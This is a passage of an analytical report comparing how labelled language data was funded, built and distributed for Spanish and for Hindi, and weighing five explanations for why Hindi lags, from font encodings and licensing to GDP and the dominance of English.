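DARPA's choice helps explain why English, Chinese and Arabic gained a lead in labelled data. It does not explain Spanish's lead over Hindi, because neither was a focus language of TIDES or EARS. Spanish already had the American datasets from the 1990s, and later DARPA programmes collected material in Spanish and English. Spanish also had sponsors in Europe.

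### European sponsors

The European Language Resources Association (ELRA) began work in 1995 as a European counterpart to the LDC, with support from the European Commission. Like the LDC, it distributes datasets made by others and licenses them for research or commercial use. It concentrated at first on European languages, so Spanish was one of the core languages in one of the two catalogues that Joshi and colleagues later counted, while Hindi was peripheral to both.

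European researchers also adopted the common task method. In 2002 the Conference on Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) held a competition for systems that find names in Spanish and Dutch text. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang, 2002) gives an example sentence in which the systems had to recognise Del Bosque as a person, Argentina as a place and Real Madrid as an organisation. The Spanish text, about 370,000 words and punctuation marks, came from the Spanish news agency EFE. Two research centres in Barcelona labelled it using European Commission funding, and the organisers gave it to the participants.

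English and German followed a year later, according to the *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (2003). English already had the name-finding tests of the 1990s, so Spanish was not really ahead, but it was in the first group of languages chosen for a dataset that researchers would use for many years.

One of the two Barcelona centres, the University of Barcelona's CLiC, later built the AnCora corpora. CLiC's *AnCora* page describes 500,000 words of Spanish and 500,000 of Catalan, mostly journalism. Annotators marked parts of speech, sentence structure, who does what to whom, which words name people or places, and which expressions refer to the same thing. The page lists nineteen annotators and shows the logos of Spain's science ministry and the Catalan government's research-grant agency.

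These extra layers make the half a million words more valuable, because a developer can use them to train a parser, a name finder or a system that works out what "she" refers to. Researchers can also study how the layers interact, since they all annotate the same texts. The terms of use are also light. For the Catalan half, Hugging Face's *AnCora CA* page asks users to cite particular papers, depending on which layers they use.

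### Translation that the law requires

Some of the most useful Spanish data came from people who were not trying to create a dataset. The European Union's language rules date from 1958 and give its official languages equal standing. Spanish became one of those languages in 1986, when Spain joined. For many years the European Parliament published its debates in all the official languages, and public money paid for the translators.

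The result is parallel text, the same content in two or more languages. To turn it into training data, software matches the records of a debate by date and speaker. It then pairs the sentences within each speech, largely by length, since a long sentence usually has a long translation. A translation system can use millions of such pairs to learn which words and phrases correspond.

Philipp Koehn, a specialist in machine translation, matched sentences across the European Parliament's translated proceedings in the eleven official languages of the time and published the result as Europarl. In the 2005 paper on the corpus, Koehn used it to train 110 translation systems, one for each direction between each pair of languages. By 2012, Europarl had nearly two million Spanish–English sentence pairs, free to download. Research agencies didn't have to pay for these translations, and none would have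 paid for that much text.

The debates can supply other labels. *MessIRve* (2024), which introduces a dataset for testing Spanish search systems, describes an earlier dataset that uses a debate's official topic as the search query and counts every speech in that debate as relevant. The parliament's records thus replace annotators' judgements. They are a crude substitute, because a speech can stray from the topic and a speech in another debate can address it.

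India's official-language law requires many central government documents to be in both Hindi and English, which created a comparable opportunity. A legal duty to translate therefore cannot fully explain Spanish's advantage. Someone also has to publish both versions in a form that software can read and match, and someone has to collect them.

### Spain's public programmes

Spain's government later began to treat language data as public infrastructure. In 2015 it adopted a €90 million plan for language technology. One dataset the plan supported consists of 1,000 clinical case reports in which experts marked the names of drugs and other substances. Researchers used it for a competition in 2019, and anyone may reuse it if they credit the source. DARPA had introduced the same method, funding shared data for research competitions, three decades earlier.

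The plan also paid for models trained on raw text. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center used 570 gigabytes of cleaned text from web pages that the National Library of Spain had archived between 2009 and 2019. In 2022 the government announced a larger programme for the "new economy of language", with €1.1 billion of public money for a wide range of projects. In January 2025 it presented ALIA, a family of openly licensed models for Spanish and Spain's other official languages.

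These sums overstate investment in annotation, because much of the money was for computing, companies and cultural projects, and a large model can be built with little new labelled data. The funding mattered for annotation mainly because it was continuous. The same institutions in Barcelona received commissions for more than twenty years, so they could keep trained annotators, guidelines and tools between projects.

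### How rich Spanish really is

Spanish still has much less labelled data than English. In 1992, the Penn Treebank had 2.9 million words and punctuation marks annotated with sentence structure. The Spanish treebank AnCora, which appeared in 2008, has about a fifth as many. The main Hindi treebank is nearly two thirds the size of AnCora, so on this measure Spanish is much closer to Hindi than to English. *MessIRve*, which appeared three decades after the first Spanish task at TREC, still reports few Spanish datasets for search systems.

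The data also represents some Spanish speakers much better than others. The news articles in the 2002 competition came from an agency in Spain, and the Spanish speeches in the European Parliament come mainly from Spain's members, but only about one in ten native Spanish speakers lives in Spain. The American search tests are a partial exception because they used a Mexican newspaper, though it supplied only edited prose from one city's press.

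Such differences can change the correct label. In Spain *coger* is the everyday verb for catching a bus, while in Mexico and Argentina it is also a vulgar word for having sex. An annotator in Madrid could reasonably mark a comment as harmless when an annotator in Buenos Aires would mark it as obscene. A larger dataset from Spain would not solve this problem. *MessIRve* instead draws its nearly 700,000 search queries from many Spanish-speaking countries.

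Someone building a chatbot for Peru therefore has less suitable data than the totals for Spanish imply. This narrows Spanish's practical lead over Hindi but doesn't eliminate it. The some twenty countries where Spanish is spoken have similar written standards and share one alphabet, so a parser trained on news from Spain is still a useful starting point for Peruvian text.

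## How Hindi data was built and why little of it circulated

Hindi, like Spanish, has a single alphabet, but in 2003 Hindi websites had no common way of encoding it. American researchers ran into this problem that June during a one-month DARPA exercise whose language was kept secret until the start. According to USC Information Sciences Institute's *USC Researchers Build Machine Translation System — and More — For Hindi*, an email announced the language late on 1 June, and teams at eleven sites in the United States and one in Britain then began work.

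The LDC had organised a rehearsal in March with Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Earlier searches had found little more than a Bible and a small news archive. In the rehearsal, eight staff found 250,000 words of news within eight hours, mostly by typing the Cebuano words for "this" and "that" into search engines. Hindi text was far more plentiful, but the teams were finding and processing it until the last days of the month.

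### Every website its own code

A computer stores text as numbers. Under a standard such as Unicode, each number identifies a letter or sign, and a font supplies only the shape. India had an older standard of this kind, called ISCII, but Strassel and colleagues, looking for text to collect, found no website that used it. The BBC and Voice of America news sites used Unicode, but neither was based in India. Almost every other Hindi news site had its own font, which numbered the shapes in its own way. The Indian parliament's website required visitors to download five fonts.

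Readers who had installed the right font saw ordinary Hindi, so publishers had little reason to change. The researchers, however, needed text from many sites in one form, and they chose Unicode. Two words from the question about the loan, क्या ("what") and लिए ("for"), illustrate the work involved in converting a site:

1. Programmers had to work out the font's numbering. The same number could stand for different signs in different fonts, so each font needed its own conversion table.
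2. The converter had to turn shapes back into letters. In क्या, the letter क joins the following य and loses part of its shape. Unicode stores the full letter and a sign that cancels its vowel, and leaves software to draw the joined form. Most font designers gave the shortened shape its own number, so the converter had to replace one number with two. Fonts also differed in which joined shapes they included.
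3. The converter had to move some signs. In लिए, the vowel sign ि stands to the left of ल, although speakers pronounce it afterwards. Unicode follows the pronunciation, while font encodings typically followed the order on the page.

A converter that worked on a short sample often failed on longer texts, which contained unusual letter sequences, foreign words and typing mistakes. Some errors produced visibly garbled text. Strassel and colleagues call the others "covert" because the text looked correct but the underlying character codes were wrong, so a program could not find the word in a dictionary.

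Unicode itself left room for such differences. Larkey, Connell and AbdulJaleel (2003), in *Hindi CLIR in Thirty Days*, list four ways of storing the vowel ओ, pronounced "o":

| Unicode numbers | Signs they stand for |
|---|---|
| 0913 | the letter ओ |
| 0905, 094B | the letter अ and the sign for "o" |
| 0905, 093E, 0947 | the letter अ and the signs for long "a" and "e" |
| 0905, 0947, 093E | the same three in a different order |

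A person reads all four as the same letter, but a simple search for one misses the other three. So the teams agreed on a standard form and shared a script that converted text into it.

Larkey and colleagues measured the effect of such clean-up on a system that searched Hindi documents with English queries. They unified variant spellings and punctuation as well as sequences of signs. Mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank higher, rose from 0.26 to 0.29, and from 0.27 to 0.33 when the system also added related English words to each query. The test had only 29 queries, too few to establish the size of the gain, and part of the gain came from spelling rather than encoding.

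### What the month yielded

By 1 July the teams had built four systems for translating Hindi into English, along with tools for searching text, finding names and answering questions. Strassel and colleagues also counted the material from the rehearsal and the full exercise:

| Material | Cebuano | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 250,000 words | over 100 million words |
| Text with an English translation | 130,000 words | over 5 million words |
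| Text with labelled names | 10,000 words | 430,000 words |
| Documents labelled by topic | none | over 2,200 |
| Documents with summaries | none | 25 |

Less than half a percent of the Hindi text had labelled names, partly because the encoding work took time away from annotation. The script also limited who could help. English speakers had matched Cebuano sentences with their translations by looking for names and numbers, leaving a native speaker little to correct. They could not do the same in Devanagari, so the organisers hired a large team of native Hindi speakers. To meet the deadline, the annotators skipped the usual second checks. They did not learn enough until the final week to see that some of the LDC's rules for labelling names, written with English in mind, suited Hindi poorly.

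Even so, the teams labelled names in more Hindi text than the 2002 name-finding competition had in Spanish. Unlike the Spanish data, theirs did not circulate widely. The LDC put it on a password-protected page for the teams in the exercise. Much of the text came from commercial publishers. The LDC considered the exercise's use of this text fair under copyright law, but that did not cover wider distribution.

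The LDC began negotiating with the publishers for distribution rights. Some of the translated text reached other researchers in 2008, after the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad (IIIT Hyderabad) refined it for a competition.

### Typing in printed books

India's government had already spent more than a decade on language data. In 1991 it started Technology Development for Indian Languages (TDIL), a programme of what is now the electronics and IT ministry. During the 1990s TDIL paid for a collection of 45 million words in 15 languages, an average of 3 million each. The Central Institute of Indian Languages (CIIL), a government institute in Mysore, kept the collection and gave it free to researchers for non-commercial use.

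This text had almost no labels. ELRA's *The EMILLE/CIIL Corpus* describes a later collection of about 93 million words in fourteen South Asian languages, in which only twenty Hindi files are annotated. In 2008 this collection was still one of only two major Hindi corpora in general circulation. The other, from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, had no linguistic labels.

In August 2003, weeks after the American exercise, CIIL's director presented the education ministry with a plan for an Indian counterpart to the LDC. CIIL's *Linguistic Data Consortium for Indian Languages (LDC-IL)*, the formal proposal, asked for 22 million rupees a year, then about half a million dollars. It planned for the project to start within six months and support itself after eight years. But LDC-IL began in April 2007 and had no proper staff until June 2008.

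Its organisers concluded that even Hindi had too little readily usable text online. This is surprising, since the American teams had found over 100 million words four years earlier. One reason may be that the organisers wanted samples from many subject areas, which news sites could not supply. The encodings would also still have been an obstacle.

LDC-IL therefore sent language specialists to the regions where people spoke each language. They brought back extracts from books, magazines and other printed material published after 1990. A large team in Mysore typed in the extracts, and specialists checked them. The staff also recorded each text's author, year and subject so users could select, for example, only scientific writing.

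Nobody had asked the copyright holders for permission, although CIIL's proposal had set aside 500,000 rupees a year for copyright and related payments. When the government's legal advisers said that even extracts needed permission, LDC-IL sent more than 10,000 letters. Most people who replied agreed, and some offered their whole works. LDC-IL removed the extracts of those who refused. It took silence as consent and promised to remove a text from later versions if its owner objected.

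### Setting a price

Before LDC-IL's first release, companies could not obtain any of the language data that the Indian government had funded since the 1990s. The government had no central system for distributing it and no clear policy on prices. TDIL's portal served mainly Indian organisations and academics doing non-commercial research.

LDC-IL's advisers set up a committee on pricing, which met at least three times without agreeing on a method. One suggestion was to recover everything the project had spent, about 200 million rupees ($3 million), but this would have made the datasets too expensive. Rajeev Sangal, who chaired a TDIL committee on language technology, proposed basing prices on the current cost of making each dataset. Recording speakers, for example, had become cheaper because fieldworkers no longer had to visit each one. LDC-IL then estimated the cost of every step in making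 each type of dataset and set the basic commercial price at 10 percent of the total.

LDC-IL's 2024 price list put its Hindi text at 51,590 rupees (about $600) and its Hindi speech recordings at 328,965 rupees (about $4,000). The formula implies that recreating the text collection would cost about $6,000. By comparison, Treebank-3 cost non-members of the American consortium $2,500. A company could therefore easily afford LDC-IL's text once it was available to buy.

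The first release came in April 2019, twelve years after the project began. It contained 31 datasets, with text in 18 languages and speech in 13. *A Gold Standard Hindi Raw Text Corpus* (Ramamoorthy, Choudhary and colleagues, 2019) describes 10.3 million words of unlabelled Hindi from 1,223 titles. Nearly half of the text comes from the mass media, and 5 percent deals with science and technology.

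Researchers outside India had already produced much more raw text by a cheaper method, downloading it from the web. *Hindi Web Texts* (Bojar, Straňák and Zeman, 2011), released from Prague with European Union support, contains 308 million words and punctuation marks, mostly from news sites. It is about thirty times the size of LDC-IL's collection and appeared more than seven years earlier. LDC-IL's collection covers a wider range of sources, and people checked its text against the originals, which would help a linguist or dictionary-maker. A developer who wants a model to learn the general patterns of Hindi would probably get more from the web text.

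LDC-IL gave its data free only to non-commercial users in India, on the grounds that the government had funded it to promote Indian languages. A student or non-profit group abroad had to register as a commercial user. CIIL had proposed admitting universities from any country for an annual fee of 20,000 rupees for Indian universities and $20,000 for foreign ones. LDC-IL staff also had to approve each request before anyone could download a dataset.

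Within eight months of the release, LDC-IL counted scores of users across its datasets, including Microsoft, Google and Samsung. Demand for any one dataset seems to have been modest. The catalogue page for LDC-IL's *Raw Corpus*, which already lists datasets from 2025, shows 31 requests for the Hindi text. If that counter is complete, LDC-IL, India's national archive of language data, had received or fulfilled about five requests a year for it.

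### Twenty-two languages at once

India's central government has a duty to promote all 22 languages in the Eighth Schedule of the constitution. Jha (2010), in *The TDIL program and the Indian Language Corpora Initiative (ILCI)*, writes that the government must consider "political compulsions" and the "electoral potential" of each language's speakers when it balances resources between languages. Jha, a linguist at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, led one of the resulting projects.

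LDC-IL's *Road map* set a five-year target of 10 million words of text for Hindi. Twelve other languages, including Assamese and Nepali, had the same target, and the rest had targets of 2 to 5 million. Hindi therefore made up 6 percent of the planned 164 million words, although more than 42 percent of Indians speak it.

The Hindi collection at least reached its target. The Assamese one is nearly as large, at 10.1 million words, while the Bengali one has 4.2 million and the first Kashmiri one less than half a million. Equal targets also made practical sense, because the amount of text a basic tool needs does not depend on how many people speak the language.

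The policy cannot account for most of the shortfall in raw Hindi text. Even if LDC-IL had devoted its entire target of 164 million words to Hindi, it would have had only about half as much as the Prague collection. Typing in printed extracts was too slow to produce as much text as downloading.

Spreading the work across languages probably did more to limit labelled data. Each language needs its own trained annotators and guidelines for cases the common rules do not settle. Jha observed in 2010 that the Central Institute of Indian Languages (CIIL) seemed to be concentrating on raw text, although language technology developers needed annotated text.

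The Indian Languages Corpora Initiative, which Jha led, was meant to help fill this gap. TDIL funded it, and eleven partner teams took part. They planned to collect 50,000 Hindi sentences about health and tourism, translate them into English and ten other Indian languages, and label the words in all twelve languages. If the sentences averaged ten words, the Hindi portion would have about 500,000 words, as many as the Spanish half of AnCora. But it would cover only two subjects, and in 2010 the partners were still waiting for a national standard for the labels.

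LDC-IL also labelled parts of speech but held the results back from the 2019 release because other annotators had not yet checked them. By December 2026 LDC-IL had released 240 datasets, including part-of-speech corpora in Hindi and fourteen other languages. They are free for students and staff of government-funded research institutes and for government bodies.

### Labelled Hindi and who could use it

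The best-known labelled Hindi corpus, the Hindi treebank, came from IIIT Hyderabad with American funding and grew out of a pilot that the institute released in 2009. Hindi word order is fairly free. राम ने सेब खाया and सेब राम ने खाया both mean "Ram ate the apple", because ने marks Ram as the one who ate. The annotators therefore used a dependency scheme, which links each word to the word it depends on. "Ram" and "apple" are both linked to "ate", whichever comes first. The labels for these links draw on the ancient Sanskrit grammarian Pāṇini, whose analysis describes the part each noun plays in an action.

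The US National Science Foundation paid for the full treebank, and four American universities worked on it with IIIT Hyderabad. The release notice on the ACL site gives its size as 425,000 words and says all the annotation in that release was done in Hyderabad. The partners also planned to add phrase structure and labels for who does what to whom. But the Hindi-Urdu Treebank project's *About the Project* page still describes the download as a "pre-release" with only the dependency labels, and asks users to register.

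Universal Dependencies offers a smaller version that anyone can download. Its maintainers converted most of the labels automatically from the Hyderabad ones. The licence requires users to credit the source, share adaptations on the same terms and avoid commercial use, so a university can train a Hindi parser on the treebank, but a company needs separate permission to use it commercially.

Companies also made labelled data. *Indian Language Part-of-Speech Tagset* (Bali, Choudhury and colleagues, 2010), released through the LDC, contains 98,450 words of Hindi from the publisher WebDunia. Annotators labelled each word by hand with its part of speech and features such as gender and number. Microsoft Research India developed the corpus with several Indian universities and set its own licence terms.

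DARPA later returned to Hindi in its LORELEI programme. *LORELEI Hindi Representative Language Pack* (Tracey, Strassel and colleagues, 2025) describes 26 million words of text, including news, discussion forums and blogs. Annotators marked names in 103,000 words, or 0.4 percent of the total, and analysed people, places and other entities more fully in 25,000. The LDC distributes the collection under its own user agreement.

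The main labelled corpora compare as follows:

| Corpus | Labelled Hindi | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Names from the 2003 exercise | 430,000 words | Participating teams only, at first |
| Hindi treebank, original version | 425,000 words | Free after registration |
| Hindi treebank, Universal Dependencies version | 351,704 words and punctuation marks | Free, non-commercial use |
| Microsoft part-of-speech corpus | 98,450 words | LDC catalogue, Microsoft licence |
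| Names in the LORELEI collection | 103,000 words | LDC catalogue, LDC licence |

These figures cannot simply be added, because the two treebank rows are versions of the same corpus and the labels serve different purposes. None of the five marks text as harmful or harmless.

### New collectors and open licences

Access improved most in the 2020s, when AI4Bharat began releasing large datasets. In 2022 the technology entrepreneur Nandan Nilekani and the philanthropist Rohini Nilekani gave 360 million rupees for a centre at IIT Madras to house the group. The donation was nearly twice what LDC-IL had spent by the time of its first release.

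AI4Bharat's 2023 collection for machine translation has 230 million sentence pairs in English and 22 Indian languages. Software found most of them by searching for matching sentences, and people translated 644,000 pairs, or 0.3 percent, for the project. Its 2024 speech collection, IndicVoices, began with 7,348 hours of recordings, of which people had transcribed 1,639, or 22 percent. The human translations and the speech have Creative Commons licences that permit commercial use worldwide if users credit the source.

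IndicVoices also covers all 22 scheduled languages, with a median of 73 transcribed hours in each. The government helped pay for it through Bhashini, a programme for translation and speech technology that began in 2022. Prokerala's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026) reports a December 2026 speech in which Bhashini's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said that for languages without digital data, fieldworkers had shown people pictures, recorded their descriptions and had them translated. State governments now run their own campaigns, such as one for Konkani in Goa, with paid and unpaid contributors. Part of Bhashini's effort therefore goes to languages that need data much more than Hindi does.

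The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, has a far larger budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) objects that over 40 percent of the budget goes to computing. Sahdev argues that computing becomes cheaper without government help and that the chips will soon be outdated, whereas India's real advantage is its many languages.

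The government's breakdown supports part of this criticism, since it gives the mission's datasets platform, AIKosh, about 2 billion rupees, or just under 2 percent of its budget. That is still ten times what LDC-IL had spent by 2019. How much new labeled data results depends on how AIKosh uses the money, because hosting existing datasets does not create new labels. AIKosh offers models as well as data, and Odisha Diary's *IndiaAI Mission Organises Workshop on AIKosh to Strengthen India’s AI-Ready Data Ecosystem* (2026) describes an August meeting on making better use of India's data.

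Official accounts of the mission have concentrated on models and computing. According to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the government told parliament in July that it had chosen 20 proposals for Indian models and approved 9.3 million hours of chip time for 237 projects. In September AI4Bharat and its partners released open models for speech recognition, translation and reading printed text, according to Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026). Such models can help with annotation, because an annotator can correct a model's transcript instead of typing one, much as the Penn Treebank's annotators corrected a program's labels.

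Some companies pay for data that others can use. Google funds Project Vaani, in which the Indian Institute of Science aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across India, transcribe about a tenth of it and release the results openly. Much more private money goes to firms that build models. Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026) reports that start-ups working on AI for Indian languages had raised $399 million that year by late October, $346 million of which went to Sarvam. The total does not show how much they spent on annotation. A company that pays people to label Hindi has a commercial reason to keep the labels private, so this investment could improve Hindi products without giving other developers more data.

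## Which explanations of the gap hold up

Incompatible fonts, restrictive licences and slow collection limited Hindi data, but they do not explain why Hindi faced these obstacles when Spanish largely avoided them. There are five common explanations. Hindi may have too little digital text. Its script and grammar may be hard for software to process. Its speakers may have too little money to attract investment. Indian universities, companies and software may use English where they would otherwise use Hindi. Finally, researchers everywhere may treat English as the default.

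Each explanation also implies something about other languages, so comparing languages can test it. Bengali and Indonesian have many speakers, with low or middle incomes. Japanese and Korean have fewer speakers, with much higher incomes. Arabic has both rich and poor speakers, and Catalan and Basque have few speakers but generous public funding. The last column of the table comes from *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021), which counted published studies of machine translation to and from English. The Wikipedia figures are from late 2026.

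| Language | Wikipedia articles | Active Wikipedia editors | Translation studies, into English / from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 172,538 | 818 | 3 / 1 |
| Bengali | 193,830 | 1,748 | 2 / 0 |
| Indonesian | 806,923 | 4,785 | 2 / 0 |
| Arabic | 1,341,731 | 5,443 | 9 / 6 |
| Japanese | 1,531,608 | 22,792 | 7 / 4 |
| Korean | 776,095 | 5,110 | 4 / 0 |
| Spanish | 2,154,378 | 36,152 | 5 / 6 |
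| Catalan | 809,629 | 2,398 | – |
| Basque | 512,109 | 1,105 | – |

### Too little text to label

If Hindi speakers publish little online, there is less text for annotators to label and for tools to process, so labelled data should increase with raw text.

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) finds four main predictors of how many AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face support a language: whether a Bible translation exists, the number of speakers, the amount of translated text and the amount of recorded speech. This is only indirect evidence about labelled datasets because the study counts models, but developers usually need labelled data at least to test a model.

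Hindi seems to fit this explanation. Its Wikipedia has about a third as many articles as the Basque one, although Basque has only about 750,000 speakers. Article counts can mislead because software can inflate them. Software wrote most of the edition in Waray, a Philippine language with a few million speakers, which has 1.27 million articles and about 80 active editors. Hindi also has fewer active editors than Basque, and that number is harder to inflate.

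Plentiful text evidently does not lead to annotation by itself. Indonesian has almost five times as many Wikipedia articles as Hindi and nearly six times as many active editors, yet Joshi and colleagues ranked it below Hindi because it had too little labelled data.

Hindi annotators had far more text available than they labelled. The main Hindi treebank is only about 0.14 percent as large as the Hindi web collection from Prague. A shortage of text can explain why a model learns less Hindi in its initial training, but it explains the shortage of labels only for kinds of text that are hard to obtain in any quantity, such as medical records or private chats in romanised Hindi. It also does not explain why so many Hindi speakers publish so little in Hindi.

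### A difficult script or grammar

In The Gradient's *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*, the linguist Emily Bender lists features that make English convenient for software: spaces separate the words, almost every character is available on every computer, most words have few forms, and word order is fairly fixed. If such features decided which languages received data, the languages most like English would have the most data.

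The difficulty of a language's script and grammar does not reliably predict how much data it has. Japanese is in the top class for data, even though it mixes Chinese characters with two sets of syllable signs and puts no spaces between words. Indonesian uses Latin letters and spaces, and its verbs do not change for person or tense, yet it is two classes lower. Arabic writing usually omits short vowels and Basque nouns have more than a dozen cases, but both languages are well supplied with data. Hindi has more word forms and freer word order than English, but it uses spaces, and its spelling follows pronunciation more closely than English spelling does.

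Grammar may still affect how much a developer gets from the available data. Joshi and colleagues cite a test in which a system had to match English sentences with their translations. It made errors on 60.7 percent of sentences in Amharic but only 7.8 percent in Arabic, a related language. They connect the difference to grammatical features of Amharic that no well-resourced language shares. But Amharic also had much less data, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from grammar.

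The difficulty of working with Hindi is the weakest of the five explanations. The American teams lost so much time to fonts in 2003 because Hindi fonts did not follow a common standard, which could have happened with any script that early computers did not support.

### Speakers with little money

Labelled data costs money, and companies expect to earn it back from customers. Richer populations also pay more tax, which governments can spend on research. If wealth explains the gap, a language with wealthy speakers should have more data than one with the same number of low-income speakers.

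Blasi and colleagues made the best-known test of this idea, as part of a study of how well language technology meets demand around the world. They used the score that Khanuja and colleagues later calculated for India, M = Σₗ dₗ uₗ, where uₗ is the utility of the technology in language l, or its performance relative to the best possible. But they made each language's share of demand, dₗ, depend on an adjustable exponent, τ, as well as on its number of speakers, nₗ:

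dₗ = nₗ^τ / Σₖ nₖ^τ

The exponent τ determines how much speaker numbers matter. When τ is 1, as in the Indian study, Hindi counts 800 times as much as Basque. When τ is 0.5, it counts about 28 times as much, and when τ is 0, every language counts equally. M is 1 if every language has perfect technology and 0 if no language has technology that works.

For translation from English, M was 0.25 when weighted by speakers but only about 0.005 when every language counted equally, since published results covered just 101 of the world's roughly 6,500 languages. The utility scale was demanding, because a utility of 1 meant matching the best score reported for any pair of languages, which was 70 points for translation between Serbian and Croatian, two very similar languages. The published score for English into Hindi was 12.5, a utility of 0.18. Translation has improved enormously since then, so these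 values are mainly of historical interest. With weighting by speakers, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish were among the languages where better technology would raise M the most.

M measures unmet demand but not its cause. To look for causes, Blasi and colleagues searched an archive of more than 60,000 papers for the names of languages. They then compared how well a language's number of speakers and its associated gross domestic product (GDP) predicted the number of papers involving it. They estimated each language's GDP by dividing every country's GDP among its languages in proportion to their speakers. For example, Nahuatl speakers make up 1.3 percent of Mexico's population, so they assigned Nahuatl 1.3 percent of Mexico's GDP.

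Many languages had no papers at all. The statistical model therefore had two parts, one for the expected number of papers and one for the chance that a language was left with none. Each part could use GDP, speakers or a constant, which made nine combinations. The researchers scored each one on how well it predicted languages left out of the calculation. These are the scores for five of them, relative to the best:

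| Number of papers | Chance of no papers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | GDP | 0 |
| GDP | Speakers | −20.2 |
| Speakers | GDP | −31.9 |
| Speakers | Speakers | −69.8 |
| Constant | Constant | −437.1 |

The model using GDP throughout clearly performed better than the one using speaker numbers throughout. The difference of 69.8 is more than five times its standard error. But speaker numbers alone achieved 84 percent of the improvement over the model with only constants, so the result does not mean that population is irrelevant.

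The two predictors also overlap by construction. A language's GDP is its number of speakers multiplied by their average income, and hence

log(GDP) = log(speakers) + log(average income)

GDP's advantage suggests that income matters in addition to population. But none of the nine combinations used both predictors in the same part of the model, so the analysis cannot show how much each contributes. It also counts papers rather than datasets. Blasi and colleagues call their investigation preliminary.

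Japanese, Bengali and Indonesian fit the explanation well, but Korean fits less well. The LRE Map is a catalogue that researchers fill in when they submit papers to certain conferences. In August 2019 it listed 961 resources for English, another 121 for American English and 130 for Spanish, according to The Gradient. Czech had more than 50. Hindi and Korean did not, although South Korea's economy is several times larger than the Czech Republic's. Czech may have had an advantage because the European Language Resources Association started the catalogue.

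The gap for Hindi is also hard to explain by total GDP. India's annual output is now roughly $4 trillion, and a little over 40 percent of Indians speak Hindi as their first language, so the method of Blasi and colleagues would assign Hindi about $1.7 trillion, close to South Korea's entire output. That figure is probably too high, because Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, two of the largest Hindi-speaking states, are much poorer than the Indian average. Still, the combined output of Hindi speakers is now large, even though they are poor individually. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the Indian economy was far smaller when the English and Spanish collections were growing.

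Income per person does not reliably predict how well language systems perform either. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (2023) compared how well systems handle regional varieties of the same language. Higher GDP was associated with better results for some translation and speech systems but not others. In speech recognition, people in richer places got worse results on average.

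The clearest exceptions are languages that received deliberate support. Occhini and colleagues found that the languages with unexpectedly many models were overwhelmingly European, including several Sámi languages with very few speakers, and they credit the European Union's support for minority languages. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Among languages with at least one model, speaker numbers explained only 30 percent of the variation in the number of models. They estimate that doubling the number of speakers is associated with only about 24 percent more models.

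Funding is therefore a well-supported explanation of the gap, but the money need not come from a language's speakers. American agencies paid for much of the Arabic data and for the 2003 exercise in Hindi, and public bodies in Spain paid for Catalan data.

### English in Indian universities and offices

In India, unlike Japan or South Korea, many of the people who could buy or write software already work in English. It is the usual language of engineering degrees, the higher courts and large companies. A bank whose managers and best customers use English has little reason to demand a good Hindi system, and a programmer who trained in English may never need one. Demand for Hindi tools would therefore be weak even among Hindi speakers with money.

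This argument could explain why Hindi has less data than its economic weight suggests, but only if the people who can switch to English have most of the influence over spending. Only about one in ten Indians reported speaking English in the 2011 census, so most Hindi speakers cannot simply switch to an English chatbot. Blasi and colleagues also ranked languages by a population figure that seems to exclude people who speak English, since it gives German only 30.4 million speakers. Hindi still came third, with 299.5 million.

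Knowledge of English does not seem to be enough to suppress demand. German had 25 translation studies into English and 33 from English, more than any other language in the ranking, even though many of its speakers know English. Catalan is stronger evidence that bilingualism is not enough. Nearly all adult Catalan speakers also speak Spanish, which has far better tools, yet Catalan has a labelled corpus the same size as its Spanish counterpart and more Wikipedia articles than Korean.

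Even if the language institutions use matters more than people's fluency in English, an established place in public life is evidently not enough to give a language more labelled data than Hindi, though it may help. Germans study and run their offices in German even if they speak English, and Catalan is the language of schools and a regional government. But Indonesian is the main language of government and higher education in Indonesia, and Bengali is the state language of Bangladesh, and both had less labelled data than Hindi in the ranking by Joshi and colleagues.

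Weak evidence suggests that official status helps a language get more models. When Occhini and colleagues ranked languages by their number of models, the numbers fell much more steeply after rank 116, and almost all the languages above that point were official languages of a state or an international body. But official status was not among the four factors that stood out in their statistical analysis. It is also a crude measure for India, where Hindi is official but much work is still done in English.

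None of these studies measured how far English has replaced each language in teaching, business and software, which a proper test of the explanation would require. The explanation remains plausible for Hindi but unproven.

### English as the default in research

Even researchers who speak another language may prefer to work on English, because it has the standard benchmarks that make it easy to show that a new method beats the old ones. Bender argues in The Gradient that reviewers often regard work on other languages as "language specific" and therefore less important, although work on English is just as specific. Some also mistake the best English result for the best result on the task as a whole, and cannot judge a paper that lacks a comparison with it.

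Bender's rule, a modest response to this habit, is that researchers should name the language they study, even if it is English. Bender first gave the advice in 2011, and several colleagues independently named it after her in 2019. When a paper reports a method for "detecting harmful text", readers can easily assume that it works in any language. Writing "harmful English text" makes that assumption visible.

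*Do we Name the Languages we Study?* (2022) found that 30 to 40 percent of articles at ACL did not name the language they studied, compared with 10 to 20 percent at LREC, a conference about language resources. Researchers who make datasets may be more likely to remember to name the language.

Safety research follows the same pattern. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and recorded the languages each one studied, checking the datasets when the text didn't name them. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Of the English-only papers, 50.6 percent never named the language they studied, while all the other papers named theirs.

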